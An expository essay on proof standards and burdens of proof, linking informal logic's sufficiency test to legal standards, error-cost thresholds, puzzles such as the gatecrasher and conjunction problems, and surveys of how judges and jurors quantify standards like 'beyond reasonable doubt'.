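# Proof standards and burdens of proof as explicit models of enough support

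## What a proof standard adds to the question of whether premises are enough

A proof standard is a rule for how much support a claim needs before anyone may accept it. A burden of proof gives one party the duty to support a claim, and that party loses if the support falls short. In a criminal trial in a common-law country such as the United States, the prosecution carries the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Outside court, people mostly argue without such rules, but they still have to decide whether the reasons given are good enough. Philosophers who study everyday argument call premises sufficient when together they give adequate reason to accept the conclusion.

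The term "sufficiency" comes from informal logic, the study of arguments people make in ordinary language. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who established the field at the University of Windsor, made sufficiency one of three tests of a good argument in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. Blair restates the tests in a chapter of Blair and Tindale's *Rigour and Reason* (2020). Premises must be acceptable, meaning worthy of acceptance, and relevant to the conclusion, and the relevant premises must be sufficient. In another widely used textbook, Trudy Govier teaches nearly the same three conditions and calls the last one good grounds. Her test of acceptability already depends on the audience. Allen (2013) quotes her as requiring of premises that it be "reasonable for the person to whom the argument is addressed to accept them".

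Under Govier's conditions, an argument that fails on relevance also fails on grounds, because premises with no bearing on a conclusion cannot supply adequate grounds for it. However, *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) points out that premises can all be acceptable and relevant and still be insufficient together. Sufficiency is therefore the last test an argument clears. It is also the hardest to apply, because the definitions don't specify how much support is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry, for example, correctly but only defines sufficient premises as those that provide enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion.

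Blair gives two easy cases. One fish on the first cast does not show that a lake is full of fish, but one touch of red-hot coals does show that they burn. He treats sufficiency between such extremes as a vague concept, like having enough income to carry a mortgage. He grants that the amount needed varies with the situation and that people can reasonably contest it. Teachers have found this awkward. In *Quantifying Support*, Black (1991) thought the three criteria were adequate as concepts but too coarse to separate arguments of different strength.

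In an invented example, someone asks an AI model whether the law should let living people donate a kidney for money, and the model argues that it should, for two reasons. Payment would attract more donors and so save patients who would otherwise die waiting for a kidney, and competent adults should be free to choose what to do with their own bodies. The model concedes that most paid donors would be poor and that the trade would exploit their poverty, but it still concludes that the law should permit paid living kidney donation.

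Two readers accept all three considerations and agree that each one bears on the question, but only one of them accepts the conclusion. Acceptability and relevance cannot explain their disagreement, and saying that they disagree about sufficiency only restates it. *Norms of Legitimate Dissensus* (Kock 2007) reproduces the political philosopher John Rawls's list of normal sources of disagreement between reasonable people, which includes a similar case in which people fully agree on which considerations are relevant but differ about their weight. Weight, however, is only one of the things the two readers may disagree about.

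### Arguments that new information can defeat

The difficulty comes partly from the kind of argument the model has written. If an argument is deductively valid, its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so a reader who grants the premises doesn't have to decide whether they are enough. The kidney argument is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion but further information can defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* entry describes such reasoning as rationally compelling but not deductively valid.

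The philosopher John Pollock gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and so has a reason to believe that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they must give up that conclusion, but they can keep every premise, because the swans they saw earlier really were white. With a deductive argument, anyone who gives up the conclusion must also give up a premise.

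Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes two ways of defeating an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying the conclusion. The black swan is one, and so is a statement by Herbert, an ornithologist, that not all swans are white. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from premises to conclusion without giving a reason to think the conclusion false. If Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert might still be right by accident, but his statement is no longer a reason to believe that not all swans are white. If that statement was the only defeater of the white-swan argument, the argument supports its conclusion again.

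Moral reasons can also be defeated. In an example the Stanford entry takes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the fact that an act would give pleasure is generally a reason to do it, but a reason against it if the people it would please enjoy the suffering of others.

In the kidney argument, the remark about poverty can be read as either of Pollock's two kinds of defeater. Read as a rebuttal, it is an argument that the law should not permit the trade because exploitation is wrong. A rebutting defeater counts against every defeasible inference to the conclusion it denies, so exploitation would count against both the lives saved and the donor's freedom. Read as an undercutter, the remark challenges only the donor's consent. A person who sells a kidney because they have no other way to pay the rent has perhaps not chosen freely in the sense the argument needs, and in that case their consent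 stops supporting permission. The argument from lives saved is unaffected, so a reader who takes the remark this way may think the lives saved are enough by themselves. A reader who takes it as a rebuttal has to set exploitation against everything on the other side. The model's text allows both readings, and the two readers may have taken different ones without noticing.

When two defeasible arguments conflict and neither is stronger, Pollock advises withholding belief. Suppose Jones comes into a windowless room and reports that it is raining, and then Smith, who is equally reliable, comes in and reports that it is not. The person inside should form no view about the weather. If a legislature forms no view about paid donation, however, the existing law stays in force, and one side has in effect won. Courts face the same problem in every case they hear, and they use the burden of proof to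 handle it.

### Four questions inside "is this enough?"

Asking whether the premises are enough means asking who has to make the case, how much support the claim needs, how to weigh the reasons for and against, and whose weights count. The two readers can agree on the answers to any three of these questions and still reach opposite conclusions.

Common-law courts divide the duty to make the case into two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence or argument for an issue to be considered at all. The judge usually decides whether it has been met, and a claim that fails here never reaches the jury. The burden of persuasion is the duty to meet the proof standard by the end or lose the issue. The jury decides whether it has been met, or the judge does in a trial without a jury. Asserting that the law should permit paid donation, without giving a reason, would not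 meet a burden of production. The AI model has offered two relevant reasons, so the remaining question is whether its argument meets the burden of persuasion.

Suppose both readers find the considerations evenly balanced. One thinks anyone who wants to lift a ban must justify doing so, and therefore rejects the model's conclusion. The other thinks anyone who wants to restrict what adults do with their bodies must justify the restriction, and therefore lets permission stand by default. They read the argument the same way and disagree only about who bears the burden. In the formal model in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020), allocating the burden can likewise produce a single outcome where the assessment of conflicting arguments would otherwise stay undecided.

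A burden of proof determines who loses a tie, but not how much stronger a party's case must be to win. Common-law systems define that with graded standards, four of which matter here. A scintilla of evidence is any evidence for the claim, however slight. A preponderance of the evidence makes the claim more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence makes it highly likely. Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no reasonable doubt that the claim is true.

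The scintilla is a very low bar. According to the legal publisher Nolo, appellate judges reviewing the decisions of administrative judges often look for "substantial evidence", which is more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance. Preponderance is the ordinary standard in American civil cases. Under Pennsylvania's suggested jury instruction, jurors picture a pair of scales and find for the plaintiff if the scales tip even slightly to the plaintiff's side. The intermediate standard is harder to define than to illustrate. 7Sage's *Burdens of Proof*, a study page for the bar exam, glosses it as "highly likely". The encyclopedia entry *Burden of Proof* notes that American states must meet it before they commit someone to a psychiatric hospital or end a parent's rights over a child. Some writers assign percentages to these standards, though not always the same ones.

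Suppose the readers agree that the burden lies with the model's side and that the reasons for permission modestly outweigh the worry about exploitation. A reader who applies something like a preponderance standard accepts the conclusion. A reader who wants clear and convincing support, perhaps because the loss of a kidney can't be undone, rejects it. Blair quotes the philosopher G. C. Goddu on why a reader might demand more. Goddu says that what counts as enough depends partly on the importance of the outcome, and that criminal courts require more than civil ones because criminal penalties are much heavier. Naming the two standards helps the readers see that they disagree about the threshold, the level of support a claim needs to meet the standard, and not about kidneys or poverty, though it doesn't tell them which standard to use. Courts developed these standards for disputed facts, so "likely"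 needs some reinterpretation before it can apply to a claim about what the law ought to permit.

Someone has to weigh the reasons before there can be a margin between them, and there is more than one way to do it. The kidney argument is what informal logicians call a conductive argument, in which several reasons, none of them decisive, together warrant the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a murder case built from a witness, a ballistics report and a threatening e-mail. When there are also reasons on the other side, the result can depend on how the reasons are combined. Suppose exploitation outweighs either the lives saved or the donor's freedom alone, but not the two together. A reader who adds up the reasons on each side will favour permission, while a reader who compares only the strongest reason on each side will not, even though both give each reason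 the same weight.

In a passage that Kock cites, Govier says that no formula or rule determines whether the reasons for a conclusion outweigh those against it. Kock goes further, arguing that the considerations in practical disputes often differ in kind, as lives differ from liberty, and so have no common scale for measuring them objectively. Blair argues that people who cannot agree on what to do may still have sufficient support for the more modest claim that a certain fact is a good reason for doing it. Both readers of the kidney argument could accept on excellent grounds that saving lives is a good reason to permit payment, and disagree only about the overall verdict.

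Someone also has to supply the weights. Theorists of argument use "audience" to mean the person or body whose assumptions and weights are used to judge the arguments. In *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010), a decision needs a justification that can withstand critical evaluation by a particular audience, which may be the respondent or a neutral third party, such as a jury, depending on the type of dialogue. The kidney argument doesn't specify an audience, and a patient on dialysis, a labourer in debt and a health minister could all accept its premises but weigh them quite differently.

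Kock gives an example, which Blair takes up in his chapter, of a disagreement in which nobody has settled whose weights to use. Dick and Jane agree on all the advantages and drawbacks of an armchair, including that it is comfortable and that it is ugly. Dick cares so much about the comfort that he wants to buy it, but Jane refuses to have it in the house. A proof standard does little to help them, because if they agree to buy the chair only when the reasons in favour are clearly stronger, Dick will find that they are and Jane will find that they are not. They would do better to decide whether to use his weights, hers or those of a friend they both trust. Blair agrees with Kock that sufficiency does not apply to the armchair, on the ground that arguments cannot resolve differences in subjective preference. He leaves open whether every disagreement about what to do involves such a difference.

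## How the law decides how much proof is enough

A court can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Requiring more proof leads it to accept fewer false claims but also to reject more true ones. In *Second-Order Proof Rules*, Pardo (2009) gives the example of Andy, who says he made a contract with Betty, which she denies. If Andy had to prove the contract with certainty, Betty would win every doubtful case, and every error would hurt Andy. Lowering the standard of proof shifts some of the risk of error to Betty. Almost no plaintiff could win if the law required certainty, so the law requires less, and how much less depends on the kind of case.

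### Three cases, three standards

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives claimed overtime pay, and their employer replied that they were outside salespeople, whom American law exempts from overtime. The trial court required the employer to prove this by clear and convincing evidence and found it liable for failing to do so, according to Law Week Colorado's *US Supreme Court Rules Preponderance of Evidence Standard Applies for FLSA Exemptions*. The Supreme Court reversed 9–0, as SCOTUSblog's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* records, and held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. Its opinion allows only narrow exceptions to that standard in civil cases. The common justification is that in a dispute over money, a mistake in the plaintiff's favour is about as bad as one in the defendant's.

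The two mistakes differ more in severity when the state wants to end someone's rights as a parent. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), a New York county had taken a couple's three eldest children into care. State law let a judge end the parents' rights permanently if the county proved "permanent neglect" by a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence. Wrongly leaving the parents' rights in place would keep the child in what the majority called "an uneasy status quo", while wrongly ending them would destroy a family that New York offered practically no way to restore.

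The majority also thought mistakes were likely. The county had experts, caseworkers and no fixed spending limit, while parents in such cases were often poor. If the county lost, it could try again, as it had done with the Santoskys. The majority noted that New York required clear and convincing evidence even for traffic infractions. But the majority did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because some things, such as a lack of affection between parent and child, are hard to prove to near certainty, and the higher standard might keep neglected children from being adopted.

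Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, argued that nobody can judge a standard of proof apart from the rest of the procedure. New York gave parents lawyers, hearings and years of help, and he thought safeguards like these could make up for a lower standard. The majority answered that lawyers and hearings only put information before the judge, and that the standard alone determines how sure the judge must be. It also insisted on setting the standard in advance for a whole class of cases, so that both sides know how the risk of error is divided.

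The U.S. Supreme Court considered the criminal standard of proof in *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a twelve-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and had sent him to a training school for 18 months, which the state could extend until he turned 18. When the boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not exclude reasonable doubt, the judge agreed, but said that the statute required only a preponderance of the evidence. New York's highest court upheld the finding and called the difference between the two standards "tenuous". The Supreme Court reversed, pointing out that this difference had apparently decided the case.

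Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurring opinion in *Winship* gives the classic rationale for having several standards of proof. A judge or jury can only form a belief about what probably happened, so some verdicts will be wrong. Because a stricter standard convicts fewer innocent people but frees more guilty ones, Harlan argued that the choice of standard should depend on how bad each kind of error is for society.

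### From the costs of error to a threshold

Harlan's comparison becomes a formula if one assumes that correct verdicts cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Accepting the claim is a mistake only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting it is (1 − *p*) × C(false acceptance). Rejecting it is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost of rejecting it is *p* × C(false rejection). Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when

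*p* > C(false acceptance) / (C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection)).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the usual reading of preponderance. Pardo quotes a similar derivation by the evidence scholar Alex Stein, who counts every error as one unit of loss. Siding with the more probable account then minimizes both the total loss and the number of errors. Someone who thought wrongly destroying a family was three times as bad as wrongly preserving one would get a threshold of 0.75, though the justices in *Santosky* gave no such figure.

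For criminal cases, lawyers often quote the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, mention Matthew Hale's ratio of five to one, which gives 0.83, and John Fortescue's twenty to one, which gives 0.95. They also quote an American judge, Jack Weinstein, who calculated in a 1978 case that Blackstone would have required "somewhat more than 90%".

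As Pardo points out, the mix of errors a court makes depends on how many of the people who come to trial deserve to win and on how good the evidence is. A court can therefore apply the threshold set by Blackstone's ratio exactly and still not make ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. Suppose that 100 defendants come to trial and the evidence makes each of them 95% likely to be guilty. With a threshold of 0.91, the court will convict them all, including about five who are innocent, and will acquit no one who is guilty.

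The formula keeps its form without the assumption that correct verdicts involve no loss. The loss from false acceptance becomes the value of rightly rejecting a claim minus the value of wrongly accepting it, and the loss from false rejection becomes the value of rightly accepting the claim minus the value of wrongly rejecting it. The threshold may change, however. For instance, if convicting a guilty person does a great deal of good, acquitting one is a greater loss, so the threshold falls.

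### Kaplow on stakes and deterrence

Making both mistakes a hundred times worse leaves the threshold where it was. Louis Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, makes this point in a 2012 article also titled *Burden of Proof*. He argues that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too, in reply to the common view that criminal cases need more proof because so much is at stake. If the formula is right, the reason for a higher threshold is that one mistake is worse than the other, as Harlan argued. A reader of the kidney argument who wants clear and convincing support because a donor can't get the kidney back also needs to show that one mistake is worse than the other, since a patient who dies on the waiting list can't be brought back either.

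Kaplow compares courts with doctors. A doctor deciding whether to operate weighs the chance that the patient is ill along with the consequences of treating and not treating, which is roughly how the formula works. No sensible doctor would operate whenever a patient was more likely than not to have a disease, without considering how surgery helps the sick and harms the healthy. Nor would anyone decide about surgery by a maxim that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy one.

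Kaplow's best threshold for courts differs from the formula's because he thinks verdicts matter largely for how they affect people's behaviour before any trial. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless or useful ones, which he calls chilling. Doctors may refuse high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits, and companies may compete less aggressively for fear of antitrust law. He thinks the best threshold balances deterrence against chilling.

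In an invented example, lowering the threshold slightly would prevent 100 harmful acts that each do 5 units of harm, and would discourage 400 harmless acts that each provide 1 unit of benefit. Society gains 500 units and loses 400, so the court should lower the threshold. This calculation doesn't use the probability that a particular defendant is liable. That probability also shifts with the threshold, which affects who does what and therefore who ends up in court. Kaplow argues that a stricter standard can increase the number of wrongful convictions in plausible settings. This could happen if more people engage in harmless conduct once they no longer fear liability for it, because courts would then have more innocent people to convict by mistake.

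Kaplow aims to maximise social welfare, meaning the well-being of everyone in society. Many people would not accept the results if they included punishing someone who was probably innocent, however much crime this prevented. They could say that a court owes it to the defendant to be confident of guilt, whether or not a conviction would deter others. Applying his account also requires estimates of deterrence and chilling that a court will rarely have. Even so, his account shows that the 0.5 and 0.91 thresholds follow from the harms of error only if one judges each verdict by itself.

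### Whether a standard is a probability

Both the formula and the everyday phrase "more likely than not" suggest that a standard of proof is a level of probability, but courts resist saying so. Pi and colleagues find it strange that judges quote Blackstone's ratio with approval but won't turn it into a number for jurors. They cite an 1887 Indiana decision that upheld a judge's refusal even to mention the ratio to the jury. They think courts should give the standard a number, partly because surveys show that people differ widely in what they take "reasonable doubt" to mean.

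There are also arguments against defining the standard of proof more exactly. McCauliff (1982) reports that the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe feared that jurors given an acceptable risk of error would convict despite a doubt they could measure. Roberts (2025), in *Standards and Methods of Proof*, defends the English practice, in which judges now preferably tell jurors that they must be "sure" of guilt, without defining the word. The judge also sums up the evidence and the law, and typically gives the jury a written set of steps to a verdict. Roberts argues that English law deliberately relies on this process rather than on the more exact definition that others would seek.

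The standard of proof might be a numerical probability even if courts are right not to tell jurors a number. Legal probabilism is the view that probability theory can be used to analyse and improve legal proof. In *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, Abrams distinguishes two claims a probabilist might make. Quantification is the claim that a probability can represent how strongly all the evidence supports guilt. Threshold is the claim that a court should convict when that probability is high enough. Philosophers have raised two well-known puzzles for anyone who accepts both claims, or their civil equivalents.

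The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed this case in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Of the thousand people watching a rodeo, 499 paid and 501 did not. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. They have no ticket records, witnesses or other evidence about him. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, so he should lose if preponderance means a probability above 0.5. Most people think he should win. If he should lose, so should every spectator the organisers sue on the same evidence, including the 499 who paid.

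Raising the threshold doesn't remove the puzzle. Abrams describes an audience of 10,000 in which exactly one person bought a ticket. Anyone in that audience is 99.99% likely to be a gatecrasher, far above Blackstone's 0.91, but a criminal conviction on that evidence alone still seems wrong. A similar case can be constructed for any threshold short of certainty. The cost formula doesn't solve the problem either, because it leads to liability. In Cohen's version, finding against all thousand spectators would produce 499 mistakes, while finding for all of them would produce 501.

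The other puzzle arises because most legal claims have several parts, called elements. To win an ordinary negligence case, for instance, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. American judges commonly tell jurors that the plaintiff must prove each element by a preponderance. If each of these two elements has a probability of 0.7, the plaintiff has proved both. But if the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the claim as a whole is more likely false than true.

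A probabilist can tell jurors to apply the threshold to the whole claim rather than to each element. With two equally probable, independent elements, each would need a probability above about 0.71, and with five, above about 0.87. That would make a claim harder to prove just because the law divides it into more parts. Criminal cases have the same problem. *Winship* requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of every fact necessary for the crime, but two independent facts that each just reach 0.91 have only about a 0.83 probability of both being true.

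The problem is usually less neat than the assumption of independence suggests. If two elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability of both can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how they are related. For example, evidence that a driver was speeding may support both carelessness and causation. Dependence can therefore make the problem milder or worse, but it doesn't explain why the law should test each element separately when the truth of the whole claim is what matters.

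### Comparing one account with another

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think both puzzles come from a mistaken picture of what jurors do. In their theory of relative plausibility, jurors compare the explanations that the parties offer for the evidence, rather than assigning a probability to a claim and checking it against a threshold. The plaintiff meets the preponderance standard if the best explanation on their side is more plausible than the best one on the defendant's side. The clear and convincing evidence standard requires the plaintiff's explanation to be clearly more plausible. A prosecutor proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt if they give a plausible explanation that includes guilt and no plausible explanation is consistent with innocence.

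Because jurors compare whole stories, they have no reason to multiply the probabilities of the elements. In the negligence case, they compare the plaintiff's account, in which the defendant was careless and caused the injury, with the defendant's account of the same events. In the gatecrasher case, the organisers have no real story about how the man they sued got in. The ticket count fits an account in which he climbed the fence about as well as one in which he paid at the gate.

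The theory describes trials well, since lawyers do present rival stories, but comparing stories can favour one that is probably wrong. Suppose the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.4 and two different stories that would clear the defendant have 0.3 each. The plaintiff has the best single story, but the defendant is probably not liable. Allen and Pardo can let the defendant argue that one of the two stories is true. But if defendants can always combine their alternatives like this, the plaintiff must again compete with every way the claim could be false, and the negligence plaintiff with 0.49 loses again. The theory therefore needs a principled limit on how far a party may combine explanations. It also needs to explain what plausibility is, if not a kind of probability.

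Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt, keeps the comparison but expresses it in probabilities. In *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013), he proposes that a civil plaintiff should win when their story is more probable than the defendant's. In the conjunction case, the plaintiff's story that both elements hold has a probability of 0.49. The defendant can say that only the first element holds (0.21), that only the second holds (0.21), or that neither holds (0.09). The plaintiff's story is more probable than each of these, so the plaintiff wins.

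Cheng's answer to the gatecrasher case uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one story is true divided by its probability if the other is true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two stories after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Cheng starts the parties at even odds and argues that the organisers' evidence would be the same whether or not this spectator paid. The ratio is then one, so the odds stay even and the organisers lose.

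This works only if the ticket count is irrelevant to whether the spectator paid. If someone begins at even odds and moves to 501 to 499 after learning the count, then by Bayes' theorem the count has a likelihood ratio of 501/499. Starting at even odds is also dangerous when there are many suspects. If a thousand people were equally likely suspects beforehand, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten points to one of them, that person is still only about 1% likely to be guilty. Like Allen and Pardo, Cheng accepts that a plaintiff can win with a claim that is probably false, since 0.49 beats 0.21 but is still less than half. A court that did this regularly would make more mistakes than one that looked at the total.

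### What would need explaining

The philosopher Martin Smith thinks that the gatecrasher evidence has a defect that no increase in probability can fix. If a witness testifies that a man climbed the fence and he didn't, the false testimony needs an explanation. The witness might have lied, mistaken him for someone else or had a poor view. If the ticket count makes it 99.99% likely that he didn't pay but he did, nothing further needs explaining, because someone had to be the one who paid. Evidence gives a claim what Smith calls normic support when, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), he argues that a conviction requires this kind of support.

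Normic support also extends from individual claims to their conjunction. If the evidence normically supports each of carelessness and causation, it normically supports the two together, because a case in which either was false would need special explanation. This holds even though the probability that all the elements are true can fall as more are added.

However, a witness who is right 80% of the time can give normic support that a 99.99% statistic can't. If courts followed Smith, they would sometimes act on less reliable evidence and ignore more reliable evidence, and it isn't obvious that this would be better for innocent defendants. DNA evidence is a hard case for Smith's test. If the police find a suspect by searching a large database, and the only evidence is a match that would occur by chance once in a million people, a coincidental match may need no explanation beyond chance. Anyone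 who wants courts to rely on such a match by itself has to reject the test or show that the match differs from the ticket count.

### Keeping the probabilities

Some probabilists deny that the probability that the defendant gatecrashed is 0.501. David Kaye argued in 1979 that jurors should lower it, perhaps to below a half, because the organisers brought only a ticket count when they could presumably have found a witness or kept better records. This is a good reply for a real lawsuit, in which jurors would wonder why the plaintiff had so little evidence, but a weaker one for a version in which everyone knows that no more evidence exists. Dale Nance, in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016), adds a separate requirement that the evidence be reasonably complete. That fits the way courts treat cases with little evidence, but it means accepting that a party needs more than a high probability.

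Abrams also keeps quantification but drops the threshold. In subjective Bayesianism, which he uses, each juror starts with a prior, the probability they give to guilt before the trial, and updates it as they hear the evidence. Two rational jurors can hear the same evidence and still reach very different probabilities because their priors were far apart. Abrams therefore proposes that jurors should acquit if at least one prior they consider reasonable, even one they don't share, would still leave enough doubt after the evidence.

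Suppose the evidence in a theft trial has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of guilt. A juror who started at odds of one to five ends at twenty to one, or about 95%, which is above Blackstone's threshold. But if she thinks it would have been equally reasonable to start at one to fifty, the same evidence leads only to two to one, or about 67%. She would convict if she applied the threshold to her own belief, but acquit on Abrams's account. Unlike a single threshold, his account recognises that a doubt can be reasonable even when the juror doesn't have it. However, the jurors now have to agree on which starting points are reasonable, and they still need some idea of how much remaining doubt is too much.

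Thomas Gordon and Douglas Walton, who helped design the Carneades system for modelling arguments on a computer, give more practical reasons for not treating proof standards as probabilities. In most disputes, nobody has the statistics to estimate the probabilities. Simple methods of combining probabilities also assume that the arguments are independent, which they usually are not. For example, two witnesses who discussed an accident before testifying do not provide twice the support of one.

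A subjective Bayesian would reply that probabilities can express someone's degrees of belief without any statistics, and that probability theory can represent dependence. Both replies are correct in principle, but fully describing how ten true-or-false statements depend on one another may take as many as 1,023 separate numbers. Bayesian networks can greatly reduce that number by recording only the direct dependencies, but someone still has to decide what those are. Gordon and Walton's reasons therefore count more against calculating probabilities in ordinary argument than against the idea that support comes in degrees.

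### If the claim is about what ought to be done

Harlan described standards of proof as standards for factual conclusions, and the procedure in *Santosky* separates facts from the decision about what to do. New York judges first decided whether the county had proved neglect, then decided at a later hearing what would be best for the children. The U.S. Supreme Court's requirement of clear and convincing evidence applied to the first hearing. Even there, the separation was imperfect. The family court judge had called the Santoskys' visits to their children superficial, and the Court worried that such vague tests left room for a judge's own values and class prejudices.

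Some disputes about legal proof would largely disappear if the claim to be proved were that the law should permit paid kidney donation. The gatecrasher puzzle is about blaming one person for what most of a group did. A law applies to a whole group, so it is proper to ask what proportion of donors would be poor or would later regret selling. There is also no count of similar moral claims, 501 true and 499 false, from which to estimate the probability of this one. Cheng's likelihood ratios would be much less useful too. It is fairly clear how probable a witness's testimony would be if a man had climbed the fence, but much less clear how probable any evidence would be if selling kidneys were wrong, unless people's moral intuitions count as evidence.

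The conjunction problem still arises when a moral conclusion needs several uncertain premises to be true together. An argument might need both that payment would increase the supply of kidneys and that poor donors can freely consent. The problem doesn't arise in the same way when the reasons are separate and each gives some support alone, as saving lives and respecting choice might. The weight of a reason like saving lives is also a measure of how much it matters, not how likely it is, so there is no reason to multiply it by the weight of respecting choice.

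We can still compare whole positions, but the main weakness of doing so remains. Unrestricted payment might look better than a complete ban but worse than a third policy that neither side has mentioned, such as compensating donors only for lost wages. Smith's question about what would need explaining also has a moral version. If payment saves lives and donors choose freely, but the law still ought to forbid it, something such as exploitation has to explain why. Abrams's test might be too demanding for moral questions, since on many of them some reasonable starting point would leave plenty of doubt.

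The dispute over how bad each kind of error is would be harder to settle for the kidney question. Kaplow notes that his medical comparison fits rules about future conduct better than punishment for past acts. A law on kidney sales is a rule about future conduct, so in that respect the simple formula suits it better than it suits a criminal trial. But people who disagree about whether a defendant is guilty can usually agree on what a wrongful conviction would be and why it is bad. The two readers of the kidney argument disagree about how bad exploitation is compared with a preventable death, and they would need to settle that before they could say which mistake is worse. If they use their own values to weigh the mistakes, they will probably choose different thresholds, for much the same reasons that they disagree about the law.

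## How far people agree on what a legal standard means

The two readers of the kidney argument might agree to accept its conclusion only if the support for it is clear and convincing. This would help them if they meant roughly the same thing by "clear and convincing", but not otherwise. Since the late 1960s, researchers have asked judges, jurors and students what the legal standards mean to them, and have given people cases to decide under those standards.

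Some of these studies ask people to put a number on a standard. Others infer from people's decisions how much evidence they need to find a case proved. A few record whether people who hear the same case reach the same verdict. People can agree on one of these measures and disagree on another. Two jurors may both say that proof beyond reasonable doubt means 90%, but reach different verdicts because one thinks the defendant is 95% likely to be guilty and the other thinks 70%. Two jurors who set the standard at 75% and 95% will both convict if both are 99% sure of guilt.

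### The numbers people name

*Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) compared answers from about 400 American judges, surveyed by mail, with those of 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students. Everyone marked on a ten-point scale how likely guilt would have to be before they would convict. Judges and students averaged 8.9, and jurors 7.9. Individual answers varied much more than these averages suggest. Nearly a third of the judges and 25 of the jurors marked ten, but 11 jurors would have convicted at five or less.

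The groups differed more over preponderance of the evidence. Judges averaged 6.1, and more than half of them marked 5.5, the first point on the scale above even odds. Jurors averaged 7.7 and students 7.6. The gap between the civil and criminal standards was therefore 2.8 points for judges and 0.2 for jurors.

In *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (2016), Seltzer, Canan and colleagues asked similar questions of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The judges translated six standards into percentages. Three apply before trial: police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest or search them, and a judge may need a substantial probability of guilt to keep a suspect in jail. The standard deviation measures how far the answers typically lay from the average.

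| Standard | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | 55.3% | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the judges put preponderance between 49% and 60%, but reasonable suspicion between 20% and 65%. Seltzer and colleagues worry that one judge could find a stop or search lawful and another could find the same one unlawful. They also point out that the judges gave nearly the same number for probable cause as for preponderance, although the law requires less for probable cause.

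The judges may agree about preponderance because they all learned the same stock definition, "more than 50%", rather than because they agree on how strong a case must be. Probable cause has no such definition, and the U.S. Supreme Court has called it incapable of "quantification into percentages". The questionnaire also offered only steps of five points, so a judge who meant 50.1% had to choose between 50 and 55.

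Even the spread for reasonable doubt matters more than it seems to. The thresholds one standard deviation below and above the average are 83% and 97%. By the error-cost formula, a judge who convicts above 83% treats a wrongful conviction as about five times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, while a judge who convicts only above 97% treats it as about 32 times as bad.

The averages for the trial standards have been fairly stable. In McCauliff's 1982 survey of 195 federal judges, as Seltzer and colleagues recalculate it, the averages were 90.3% for reasonable doubt and 56.0% for preponderance. But the average for reasonable suspicion was only 30.9%, 11 points below the later figure. McCauliff surveyed federal judges and Seltzer's team surveyed mostly state judges, so the difference may not reflect a change over time.

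These surveys have affected at least one case. In Washington, D.C., a judge found a juvenile guilty of robbery on the word of one witness, who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. An appeals court reversed the finding in 2004, partly because the judges Simon and Mahan surveyed had put proof beyond a reasonable doubt higher than that. The dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

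Members of the public agree less than judges do, for example about what the English instruction to be "sure" of guilt means. *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2025) analysed questionnaires from 1,152 people eligible for jury service. New Law Journal's *How sure is 'sure' enough?* (2026) reports that 76% of these respondents thought they had to be absolutely certain, while 10% thought probable guilt was enough. Only 5% correctly identified both the level of probability and the kind of doubt meant by the legal standard.

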